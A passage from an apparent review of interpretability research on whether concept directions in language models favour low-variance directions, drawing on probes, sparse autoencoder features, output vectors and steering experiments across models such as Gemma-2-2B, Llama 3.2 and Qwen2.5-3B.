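Fourteen models show the preference clearly. The two Llama 3.2 models match the isotropic directions, and OLMoE leans the other way.

Subtraction might produce the preference by cancelling high-variance components that both sides of a contrast share. To check this, Acharya and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features and probe weights, neither of which is computed by subtracting averages. Both had negative scores, with very small p-values. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the probes averaged −0.185, hardly below the −0.175 of isotropic directions. The autoencoder results are stronger for Gemma-2-2B, where nearly all the curves fell below the random band.

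Concepts built from output vectors showed the opposite tendency. In four models, they scored +0.05 to +0.10, compared with −0.07 to −0.12 for differences between random token pairs. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the model rotates concepts into quieter directions as it processes text. Park and colleagues' theory offers a simpler explanation. In that theory, a concept's activation direction is Cov(γ)⁻¹ times its output direction, which shrinks the high-variance components and enlarges the low-variance ones. The contrast between activations and output vectors could then be evidence for the causal inner product rather than against it.

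"Low-variance" here also refers to the output vectors, so the finding doesn't show that concepts avoid the directions in which activations vary most. It therefore can't by itself justify whitening activations by their own covariance.

Steering gave mixed evidence that the low-variance directions are safer to change. Acharya and colleagues took two parts of each concept vector, one in the top tenth of the eigenvectors (high variance) and one in the bottom tenth (low variance), and steered with each separately. In Gemma-2-2B, at one strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity by 4.8% and the low-variance part by 1.8%. Both Llama models they tested showed the same asymmetry at some strengths, but the researchers chose those strengths after seeing the full range. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-3B did not show it. In Qwen2.5-3B at the highest strength, the high-variance part raised perplexity by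 82%, while the low-variance part raised it almost two-thousandfold.
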